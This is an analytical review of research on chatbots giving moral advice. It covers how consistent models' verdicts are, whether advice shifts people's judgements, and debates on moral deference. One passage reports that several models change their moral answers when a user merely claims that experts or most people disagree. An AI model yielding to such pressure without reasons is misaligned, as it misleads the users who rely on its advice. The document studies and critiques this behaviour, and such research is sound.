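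On 100 unedited posts, asking for reasons before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts and produced more that blamed everyone or no one. The rate of change is probably lower for ordinary posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva balanced this sample so that the four verdicts were equally common at the start, which meant that half of the posts came from the two least steady categories. In the full collection, more than half of verdicts blamed the other person, the steadiest category.

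When the researchers gave the models a post with no instructions, 21% of replies contained no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, found something similar with 690 invented questions like "Was I wrong?". None of their four models refused to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit judgement 65% of the time, but the other three more often discussed the situation without giving one. Tests that force a verdict may exaggerate how often users get opposite advice, because in an ordinary chat some of the variation would appear as a difference in emphasis.

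Many models can write extended reasoning before they answer. When Madur switched this mode on and off, the majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models' labels for their own approach, such as "utilitarian" or "deontological", changed more often than their verdicts. Even with extended reasoning, verdicts can still depend on the layout of the request. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, format changes altered 19.4% of verdicts.

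### Pressure in either direction

Users also argue back, and a good advisor would change its answer for a good reason and otherwise keep it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama and Qwen families, by telling them, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, strong pressure corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and made 31.8% of right ones wrong. On moral questions the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models follow moral pressure whether or not it improves the answer.

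That conclusion is doubtful because, before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, pushing it towards a label should change its answers about as often as pushing it away. The experiment does show that a bare appeal to authority or popularity can change many moral answers, though the share varied from 10.4% of initially "correct" answers for Llama-3.1-70B to 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

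### Whether newer models are steadier

Recent models usually give the same verdict when a scenario is rerun or reworded. Each of the five models Madur tested gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, although ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The more capable models in Saim and Jiang's test were also less sensitive to emotion. These results can't be compared directly with those from Reddit posts, which are longer and messier than Madur's scenarios.

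Yes-or-no questions are a clear exception. Huang found at least one measurable bias in every model and setting, and the newest models were not the least biased. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 was affected by the answer word, its position and its label, but these effects were all small at maximum reasoning. A model's steadiness can therefore depend on a setting the user may never have checked.

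Models that each give steady answers can still disagree with one another. Madur's five models were unanimous on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, which included versions of the footbridge case, any two models agreed on average only about as often as chance would predict. Extended reasoning seemed to reduce the disagreement, but the sample was too small to be sure. On a hard question, the advice a user gets may depend more on which chatbot they ask than on random variation in that chatbot's answers.

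### What readers' ratings measure

Consistent advice can still be wrong. The simplest way to test its quality is to ask people to rate it. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source and preferred GPT-4's to those written by undergraduates.

*AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for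 nuance did not differ significantly.

Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this by giving an earlier model, GPT-4, twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed it one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would matter less. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and people recruited online. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the model and Appiah scored about the same. In direct comparisons, raters chose the model's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out an even split.

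These results make it hard to dismiss chatbot advice as obviously poor, but they don't show that it is right. Raters can judge much more easily whether a reply is clear, kind and plausible than whether its conclusion is correct. In the Scientific American article *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that someone reading quickly might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah had thought about at length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that the model's style explains its high ratings.

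A rater also normally sees only one of the replies a model might give. In the 60–40 case, "tell your parents" and "keep your promise" could each come with four well-written paragraphs and score six out of seven. If one of them is wrong, readers can't tell which from the ratings.

A rater cannot detect a bias that appears only across many replies. A study co-authored by Maximilian Maier found that models favour inaction over action even more than people do. Maier told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that high ratings for a chatbot's advice do "not mean that their advice is actually more sound."

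Matching Appiah wouldn't show that the advice is sound either, since ethicists disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts how to advise doctors. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it would reproduce the opinions of whoever trained it.

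### Judging the reasoning

Researchers can assess the quality of a model's moral reasoning even when there is no agreed right answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found that three quarters compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the majority view of online workers. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict.

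They propose looking for the qualities we expect of a reasonable person, who reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. By this standard, two advisors could disagree about the brother's debts and both be reasonable, but an advisor that ignored the promise would be unreasonable even if it reached the same conclusion as the majority.

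Their other main complaint is that nearly all the studies used cases with the morally important facts already picked out. A real user might mention the lease in passing and leave out that her brother has promised to tell their parents next week. A good advisor would ask questions to find out such facts, but only three of the 69 studies tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

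Lazar has since become more optimistic about written cases. In one project, his group had models write the criteria for marking a moral analysis, and the results matched those of expert philosophers by as much as 89%. Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". That seems plausible for cases already written up well, but it is weak evidence of how models handle conversations in which the user has left out much of the story.

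### Whether a hard dilemma needs one answer

The strongest reason to want consistent advice is fairness. If two sisters are in the same position, it is hard to justify advising one to speak and the other to stay silent because one of them mentioned the weather. People who write well or know how to question a chatbot could also get better advice than people who don't.

A chatbot's reasons should also be consistent. If the parents' ignorance of the risk is enough to justify breaking a promise in one case, it should count for something in the next. Disagreement between moral theories can't excuse every inconsistency. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes tests in which models judged similar scenarios inconsistently even when told to follow a single ethical school.

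On the other hand, requiring a chatbot to give the same verdict every time could make some errors worse. Suppose that dilemmas have better and worse answers, and that a model gives the better one 60% of the time in 70% of dilemmas and 40% of the time in the rest. Users then get the better advice 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). If the model always gave its more frequent answer, they would get the better advice 70% of the time, but in the remaining 30% of dilemmas every user would get the worse advice, up from 60% of users. A popular chatbot could repeat such a mistake to millions of people, whereas a human advisor's mistake affects only a few.

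Researchers can also train a model to be consistent without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training reduced how often the order of the options changed the model's verdict, from 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas to 6.6%. But when researchers gave the model each side's account of the same conflict in turn, it still sided with the narrator both times in 44% of cases, almost as often as before training.

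In close calls, it makes more sense to expect a chatbot to give consistent reasons and admit uncertainty than to reach the same verdict every time. For example, a woman may have promised her brother not to tell their parents about something that puts them at risk. A chatbot could tell every user in her position that the promise and the risk both matter, that it would help to give her brother a chance to tell their parents first, and that reasonable people would disagree about what to do if he refuses. Two users could get this same advice and still make different choices.

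## The first test of whether chatbot advice changes moral judgement

Contradictory moral advice would do little harm if people ignored it. Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether they do, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They found that its advice changed people's judgements of the trolley cases, even when people knew the source, and that people underestimated the effect. Later experiments support the finding that advice can change moral judgements, but it is less certain how large the effect is and whether people underestimate it.

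### The experiment

On 14 December 2022 the researchers asked ChatGPT, in various wordings, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

A week later, 1,851 US residents took part in a five-minute online experiment that paid $1.25. Each read either the switch or the bridge dilemma and a screenshot of one of the six answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. In half the conditions, the researchers named ChatGPT as the source and explained that it was an AI chatbot built to imitate human conversation. In the other half, they removed every reference to ChatGPT and attributed the same text to a "moral advisor". They randomly assigned participants to 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two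 sources and three versions of each argument.

Afterwards, participants had to pick out who had advised them and what the advice was. As preregistered, the researchers analysed only the answers of the 767 people (41%) who got both right.

The advice made the biggest difference in the bridge dilemma. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, reports that when the text came from a "moral advisor", 72% of those who read an argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push the man, compared with 17% of those who read an argument against. When it came from ChatGPT, the figures were 63% and 25%. In both cases, most participants sided with the advice they read. The team found similar splits in May 2023: 75% to 18% and 70% to 27%.

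In the switch case the advice also shifted judgements by more than chance could plausibly explain, but the shift was smaller, as Ostermaier told Jørgensen (2023), in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*

### Whether the source mattered

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect of the advice as almost the same whether or not people knew it came from ChatGPT. Their results for the switch case fit this description, showing no sign of a difference. In the bridge case, however, opposing advice produced a gap in judgements of 55 percentage points when it was attributed to a moral advisor and 38 when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

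The 17-point difference between those gaps narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). If the source made no difference, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 34 points. Naming ChatGPT may therefore have had no effect or may have removed more than half of the advice's influence.

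The comparison is also an imperfect test of disclosure, because the flattering label "moral advisor" may have given the text extra authority. *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a set of slides by Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023), presents the comparison as covert versus open use of AI. To separate the effect of disclosure from that of the label, the researchers would have needed another group that read the same text with no source named.

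### Whether people noticed the influence

Of the participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, and that figure could be accurate. If 44% of people would have approved of pushing the man without advice, ChatGPT's advice raised approval by 19 points in one group (to 63%) and lowered it by 19 points in the other (to 25%). If it moved people only in the direction it argued for, it changed the judgement of 19% of them, and about 80% could truthfully say that it had made no difference.

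The researchers' better evidence comes from the judgements people said they would have made without the advice. The advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have held similar views beforehand. Yet these hypothetical judgements followed the advice in both dilemmas and with both sources. If people could discount the advice correctly, the judgements would have been about the same whichever argument they had read. With ChatGPT as the source, the effect was no weaker on the hypothetical judgements than on the real ones. Many people seem to have mistaken the view they had just read for one they already held.

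Only 67% of participants thought the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Krügel and colleagues take this as a sign that people are overconfident about how stable their own moral views are.

### What the exclusions could have done

Dropping 59% of participants is a serious weakness because the checks came after the advice. Random assignment had made the original groups comparable, but the remaining groups may not be, since the advice could have affected who passed.

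One fairly harmless possibility is that those who failed skipped the advice, since many people in paid online studies skim. Advice they hadn't read couldn't have influenced them. If this was true of everyone who failed, the 38-point effect on the bridge would shrink to about 16 points across the whole sample (0.41 × 38). The larger figure would still apply to people who read the answer, as someone who has asked a chatbot a question presumably does.

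Excluding people who failed the checks could create a false effect if people tended to misremember the advice as agreeing with them. Suppose the advice influenced nobody, 40% of each group approved of pushing the man, and 56% of people passed the checks when the advice matched their view but only 25% when it didn't. About 41% would pass overall, as in the real experiment. Among those who passed, approval would be 60% in the group that read arguments for pushing and 23% in the other group. This gap is close to the one Krügel and colleagues found for ChatGPT, but in this example the exclusions cause all of it.

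A distortion that strong seems unlikely in a five-minute study, but a milder one could have inflated the results and would also weaken the evidence that people failed to notice the influence. In the example, hypothetical judgements would follow the advice just as closely as real ones, yet everyone who denied being influenced would be right. Analysing all 1,851 people by the advice they were assigned would have avoided the problem, but the article gives results only for the 767.

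### What happened with a comparison group

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also pointed out that Krügel and colleagues had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so they could not tell whether arguments for the sacrifice had raised approval, arguments against it had lowered approval, or both.

Ikeda first asked 111 people in Japan for their judgements without advice. About half (50.5%) approved of diverting the trolley, and 22.5% approved of pushing the man. In a second study, 1,814 other people each read advice written by GPT-4 and then made one of four decisions, two of which were the trolley cases. Ikeda attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or an expert. Advice for or against diverting the trolley moved judgements in the same direction, but Ikeda found no significant effect of advice about pushing the man.

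Ikeda reports no exclusions like those in the earlier study, so the switch result is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on them. The bridge result is harder to interpret. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not sway a judgement driven by negative emotion, or that Japanese participants may be especially resistant to such arguments. The two studies also used different texts, and the exclusions may have exaggerated the American result.

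In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) included a no-advice group in an experiment with 1,168 people and nine dilemmas. Advice based on moral rules reliably made people more likely to follow the rule. Utilitarian advice had little effect, and it didn't matter whether the advice supposedly came from AI or a human expert. The small effect of utilitarian advice is hard to reconcile with the 63% who approved of pushing the man in the first study. Most people normally reject pushing him, so a utilitarian argument must have changed many minds there, unless the exclusions account for much of the result.

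### Screenshots, trolleys and an old model

Landes and colleagues object that participants read pre-written advice rather than talking to a chatbot. They couldn't ask a follow-up question or challenge a weak argument. The advice was also ChatGPT's answer to a general question about sacrificing one person for five, not to a question about a man on a bridge. The result therefore shows only the effect of reading one piece of text. A real conversation could have more influence, because the chatbot can respond to a user's particular doubts, or less, because the user can ask for the other side.

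The conclusion is also limited because the trolley problem is far removed from everyday life. People may resist advice more when the decision concerns their own family, or they may be more open to it because they are less sure what to do. Ostermaier told Jørgensen that he suspected uncertain people were more easily influenced. Later experiments with everyday dilemmas have also found that advice shifts judgements, but the percentages from the bridge case can't be assumed to hold for family decisions.

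OpenAI has replaced the 2022 model many times, and the team noted in a follow-up that ChatGPT had stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. The model's age matters a lot for the claim that ChatGPT gives contradictory advice, which the researchers based on a few answers to one question. It matters less for the claim about influence, because they measured reactions to six short texts, and people could react in much the same way whichever model wrote them. But few people had much experience of chatbots in December 2022, and those who have since used one for years may now trust it either more or less.

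### Contradictory and uniform advice

A newer model that always gives the same answer would remove the contradiction but could have a larger effect on public opinion. Imagine 1,000 people who have each promised a brother to keep his debts secret. Without advice, 500 would think they should tell their parents and 500 that they should keep the promise. Suppose advice changes the minds of one in five people who disagree with it.

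Suppose 500 people think they should speak and 500 think they should keep quiet. A chatbot tells a random half of each group to speak and the other half to keep quiet, so 250 people on each side get advice they disagree with. If 50 on each side change their minds, the split is still 500 to 500. Polls before and after would show no change, even though randomly assigned advice has changed what 100 people think they ought to do.

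If the chatbot tells everyone to tell their parents, it again changes 100 minds, but all in the same direction. Now 600 people think they should tell their parents and 400 think they should not.

More generally, if a share *p* of people would favour speaking without advice, a share *q* receive advice to speak, everyone else receives the opposite advice, and advice persuades a share *s* of those who disagree with it, then

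share in favour afterwards = *p* + *s*(*q* − *p*).

Advice moves opinion towards the chatbot's mix of answers, so contradictory advice leaves average opinion unchanged only if that mix matches what people already think. If 80% favoured speaking at the start and the advice was evenly split, the share would fall to 74%.

The formula also assumes that both kinds of advice are equally persuasive. If rule-based advice persuades people and utilitarian advice hardly does, as in Wolff's experiment, evenly split advice would shift opinion towards the rule. In the example, if only the advice to keep the promise changed minds, 50 people would switch to silence, leaving 450 in favour of speaking.

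In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) found both patterns in two OpenAI models from 2024. They asked each model 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the switch case and told it to give only a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise refused or avoided a clear answer. The reasoning model o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time. If half of users would approve of pulling the lever without advice, and clear advice again persuades one in five of those who disagree with it, GPT-4o would raise approval from 50% to about 51% and o1-mini would raise it to about 60%.

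The formula also helps assess Krügel and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT "corrupts" moral judgement. Ostermaier compared ChatGPT's advice to a coin toss. If a question has a right answer, coin-toss advice with the same persuasive power would lower the share of people who find it from 70% to 66%, but would raise it from 30% to 34%. Random advice therefore makes judgements worse on average only where people would otherwise have been right more than half the time. Philosophers disagree about the answer to the trolley problem, so the experiment can show that people's judgements became more arbitrary, but not that they became worse.

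### Disclosure and digital literacy

Krügel and colleagues considered designing chatbots to decline moral questions or present both sides. They doubted this would be enough, because everyday dilemmas are subtle and a chatbot may not recognise them. Since telling people that the advice came from a chatbot hadn't protected them either, they proposed better digital literacy, including understanding the limits of AI and asking a chatbot for opposing arguments.

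The experiment did not test that remedy, and its results on disclosure give some reason to doubt it. If knowing that the adviser is a chatbot makes little difference, more facts about chatbots may not help much. Ostermaier and colleagues' slides describe an earlier experiment in which people had to choose between friendship and duty. Some learned that the algorithm's advice was based on the views of convicted criminals, yet it influenced them about as much as an impartial human adviser did.

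However, telling people that advice comes from a chatbot doesn't tell them that a second attempt may produce the opposite verdict, which would give them a specific reason for caution. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll noted that the researchers did not report how well participants understood the way ChatGPT produces its answers. In the study's preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) cite evidence that people become wary of algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, but someone who asks a moral question only once never sees ChatGPT contradict itself.

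There is some direct evidence that training can help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had some of their 274 participants play a language model being trained, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular cause or book a featured hotel. The training reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of people would otherwise accept a request, about 37% would accept it after the training. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction. Acceptance fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the training may have made people harder to persuade in general rather than better at telling good requests from bad ones.

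Results from other tasks are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy course improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, but it cites a 2025 experiment in which brief training did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers.

Knowledge of AI may also not be enough, since the same text influenced people at least as much when it came from a "moral advisor". *Justification optional*, the published version of the follow-up, suggests that people may need ethical literacy as well. For the woman with the indebted brother, that could mean working out her obligations to him and to her parents before she asks the chatbot, then asking for the best case against its recommendation. People who believe the advice hasn't influenced them have little reason to ask for that opposing case.

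## Whether people weigh the reasons or follow the recommendation

Advice can change a moral judgement because its reasons are convincing or because the person defers to the advisor. Experiments by two teams suggest that a chatbot's recommendation shifts moral judgements about as much without reasons as with them. This is good evidence that people will follow a recommendation without reasons, but weaker evidence that reasons add nothing.

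### Why deference seems worse in morals than in physics

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, published a decade before ChatGPT, Howell (2012) imagined a phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Relying on the map app seems fine, but relying on the moral app to decide whether to eat meat seems wrong to Howell, even if moral questions have true answers and the app gives them.

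Howell doubts that deferring to others on moral questions seems odd only because we can't check an advisor's record without already knowing the right answers. Most of us can't check a scientist's record either, and a person could test an advisor on questions they are sure about before trusting it on harder ones. He also describes a man with amnesia who learns what he used to believe. If he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again, but it seems odd for him to readopt the belief that abortion is wrong just because he once held it, even though he has no particular reason to distrust his former self.

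Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that deference fails to provide moral understanding. Someone who takes a physicist's word for the age of the universe gets a true belief, which is what most people want from physics. Hills thinks that in morals we should also grasp why the belief is true, and she treats that grasp as a set of abilities. A woman who understands why she should tell her parents about her brother's debts can follow someone else's explanation and give her own. She can draw the conclusion from the reason (they are about to take on a risk they can't see) and identify the reason when given the conclusion. She can also do this in similar cases, such as when a friend is about to buy a car with a hidden fault. Hearing a verdict rarely gives anyone these abilities.

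Understanding helps people judge new cases correctly, and Hills thinks it also affects the moral worth of their actions. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He means well and acts rightly, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make the action right, so in her view his action lacks moral worth.

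Howell thinks the problem lies in the person's character, because a judgement taken on trust may have no connection to their feelings, motives and other beliefs. Hills points out that a gut feeling can be just as disconnected, and that trusting a good advisor could be the first step towards a better-connected set of beliefs.

How much this matters depends on what the user takes on trust. The woman might accept a chatbot's word about what a guarantor owes, and Howell sees little wrong with deferring on facts. She might instead say that she values both loyalty and honesty and ask which should win here, using the chatbot to work out what her own values imply. Howell finds that somewhat troubling, and more so if she can't tell whose values shaped the answer. He is most troubled when someone adopts a new value, such as the view that debts should never be private within a family. A single chatbot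 reply can invite all three kinds of deference without distinguishing them.

### The case for deferring

In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose the woman would judge cases like this correctly 70% of the time and knows an advisor who gets 85% of them right. Deferring would halve her risk of error, from 30% to 15%. If she insists on working it out herself, her parents and brother bear the extra risk. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even required.

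Hills discusses several other defences of moral deference. Karen Jones describes Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. She thinks he should believe the women who point it out, even when he can't see it himself. Paulina Sliwa thinks the usual examples are misleading. Some involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and that ignorance is itself alarming. Others involve questions so disputed that no one could identify a reliable source. Hills accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to find a good advisor and do as they are told. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects all the main explanations of what is wrong with deference, including the one based on understanding, but still defends a moderate suspicion of it.

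The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hills allows deference in some circumstances, and Enoch's argument supports deference only when the advisor is the better judge. Nobody has shown that chatbots are better judges of hard dilemmas than the people who consult them.

Even a poor judge can prompt someone to notice a good reason. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine a researcher whose colleague regularly jokes that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that she has. Her colleague knew nothing about the error, but she could check for herself. A user can likewise learn from an unreliable chatbot if they check what it says themselves.

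### The philosopher and the chatbot

Landes, Francis and Everett ran three studies to find out whether people weigh the reasons in moral advice or follow the recommendation. In one of their dilemmas, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The self-interested advice was that the online sale was a fair market opportunity and the uncle would probably understand. The altruistic advice was that keeping the promise would build trust worth more than the money.

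In the first study, 189 people in the UK read advice on six everyday dilemmas and marked on a 100-point slider what they thought should be done. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Those who read self-interested advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more self-interested than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author did not significantly change this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 versus 51 out of 100).

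The study's results are weak evidence that the philosopher and the chatbot were equally persuasive. The published statistics imply that one advisor could have been up to 13 points more influential than the other, or up to 9 points less, a wide range for an effect of about 14 points. The difference in trust was also small. If influence rose in exact proportion to rated reliability, a philosopher who moved people by 14 points would have moved them less than 2 points more than a chatbot did. A study of 189 people had almost no chance of detecting that difference, so its results are compatible with trust mattering a good deal.

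### A chatbot with a bad record

The second study created a much larger difference in trust. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which was presented as an experimental chatbot but was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half of the participants useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. When a participant in the second group asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants.

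People rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the absurd version at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then saw their original dilemma again, with one of the sensible passages from the first study presented as AdviceAI's latest answer.

Judgements changed by an average of 18.5 points. That figure counts movement in either direction, including movement away from the advice. The researchers' statistical model gives the net shift towards the advice, which averaged about 13 points:

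| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Shift after self-interested advice | Shift after altruistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Absurd | 17.6 points | 11.5 points |

Altruistic advice probably had less effect because people already leaned towards the altruistic option and so had less room to move towards it. Some people moved across much of the scale, while many others must have moved only a little.

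Here the evidence that trust made little difference is much stronger. With the useful chatbot, the two kinds of advice pushed judgements about 24 points apart. The absurd chatbot's estimated effect was slightly larger, and the results are hard to reconcile with its true effect being more than about 5 points smaller than the useful chatbot's.

This result should trouble defenders of deference and Hills equally. Under Enoch's argument, people should look for direct evidence of how good an advisor is. Participants had that evidence, but it had no detectable effect on how far they followed the next answer. Their response may have been reasonable, though. The last answer was plainly better than the earlier ones, and people who read it raised their rating of the absurd chatbot from −33 to about 1. They believed they were testing an unfinished product, so some may have assumed that it worked better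 on this kind of question.

The result could also mean that people ignored the chatbot's record because they were judging its arguments, which would be more encouraging. To test this, Landes and colleagues had to remove the arguments.

### Advice without reasons

In the third study, 663 new participants used the good version of AdviceAI and then read one of three passages, all recommending the self-interested option. The first was the reasoned advice from the earlier studies. The second gave only the recommendation and restated the dilemma to reach about the same length. The third gave ridiculous reasons, such as the risk that laptops would become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for $200, and a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels that a higher price would bring fame.

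The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards selling online. The reasoned advice moved them about 10 points, judging from the published averages, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The ridiculous reasons moved people 6.9 points the other way, towards keeping the promise to the uncle.

The researchers infer that participants weren't persuaded by the arguments. They think people check advice for anything obviously wrong and, if they find nothing, adopt the recommendation because the chatbot made it. They call this a rule of "seems good enough" and compare it to the way people glance over computer code or a routine email from a chatbot before using it. People become suspicious when the answer itself gives absurd reasons, but not when the chatbot has answered earlier questions absurdly.

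Participants, however, mostly denied that the chatbot's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. Those who read advice with reasons also reported rethinking more in response to it than those who read only a recommendation, but their answers didn't move significantly further.

### How well "good enough" fits the results

Although the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly, one may still have worked better than the other. The researchers chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.25 in the final ratings. With a standard deviation of about 35 points, that is almost 9 points, more than the entire effect of the bare recommendation. The study was more precise than this target suggests because everyone answered both before and after the advice. Even so, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 7 points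 for the added effect of reasons, so reasons could have added nothing or doubled the effect.

The results also varied between samples. The same self-interested passages, from a chatbot with the same good record, moved people by 17.6 points in the second study and about 10 in the third. That gap is larger than the difference between advice with and without reasons that the third study was designed to measure.

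A more basic problem is that the reasoned advice contained little that people didn't already know. The main argument for selling the laptop online is that it brings in another $100, which is already in the dilemma. The bare recommendation also includes this reason, since it advises the user to "sell the laptop for more money". Someone who weighed every reason might therefore respond to both passages in the same way. The "good" reasons also weren't especially good. In the first study, people rated the quality of the self-interested advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. Comparing mediocre reasons with none can't show how people would respond to a strong argument they hadn't thought of.

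The restated dilemma might itself have influenced people. Reading the situation a second time gives them a chance to reconsider, and the wording was less neutral than the researchers intended. It described the uncle's offer as a "financial transaction" and the online price as a "new opportunity", which makes a family promise sound like business. The study had no group that read the restatement without a recommendation, so it can't separate the effect of the restatement from that of the recommendation.

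Self-interested advice may also be a special case. Many people would like the extra $100 but feel they shouldn't take it, so they need only permission from an advisor, not an argument. Advice to keep a promise wouldn't work this way, because people don't need permission to do that. The researchers chose self-interested advice because it had produced the larger effect, so they didn't test whether a bare recommendation to be generous would work as well. The woman with the indebted brother has a different kind of problem, since she could defend either choice as the moral one.

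The response to the ridiculous reasons also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers suggest that people take the mention of sentient laptops as a sign that this particular answer is unreliable, so they stop deferring to it. That explains why people would ignore the advice, but not why they would move in the opposite direction. Perhaps some took the silliness as a sign that there was no good case for letting the uncle down, which would be a way of weighing reasons. The researchers had not predicted the reversal and rightly treat it with caution.

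Unless the restatement explains the effect, the third study shows that people will move towards an option when a chatbot recommends it without giving an argument. It leaves open how much they would also respond to a good argument.

Hills's account of understanding suggests a more direct test. After a chatbot advises participants on a case about a laptop, researchers could ask them about a similar case, such as a bicycle promised to a neighbour, without telling them what the chatbot would say. People who had grasped the reason for the advice should apply it to the bicycle, while people who had only adopted the verdict might not. Researchers could also tell participants afterwards that the recommendation had been picked at random. If people had deferred to it, their judgements should then move back towards their earlier views.

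### Other experiments with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, who ran the 2023 trolley experiment, independently reached a similar result. In *Justification optional*, they report a preregistered experiment in which 1,269 people read advice on the bridge dilemma, with or without a short justification. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor. In both cases, people accepted advice with a justification no more readily than advice without one.

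They offer a slightly different explanation from "good enough", suggesting that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone torn between two bad options wants to stop deliberating, and a recommendation for either one lets them do so. If so, people also do this with human advisors, and chatbots make it more common because they are available at any hour for almost any question. Under this theory, bare recommendations should have the most influence over people who are undecided and find the decision unpleasant. Comparing reasoned with unreasoned advice doesn't test that prediction.

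Two teams got the same result with very different dilemmas, which is encouraging, but their experiments share a weakness. The justification for pushing the man is that five people will live, which every reader of the dilemma already knows. One team has also become more cautious about its conclusion. It titled its preprint *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, but in the published title it says only that the advice "can still influence" them.

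At least one experiment suggests that people do weigh the reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that unexplained AI recommendations influenced moral judgements less than the other kinds of pressure it tested, whereas recommendations with reasoning influenced them about as much as human social pressure did. In interviews, participants who had read the reasoning said they took it into account. Interviews are poor evidence of what changed someone's mind, since people in the trolley experiment were bad at judging how advice influenced them, but the difference between the experimental groups is stronger evidence. The explanations in this study set out moral principles, which may have given people more to think about than a reminder that $300 is more than $200.

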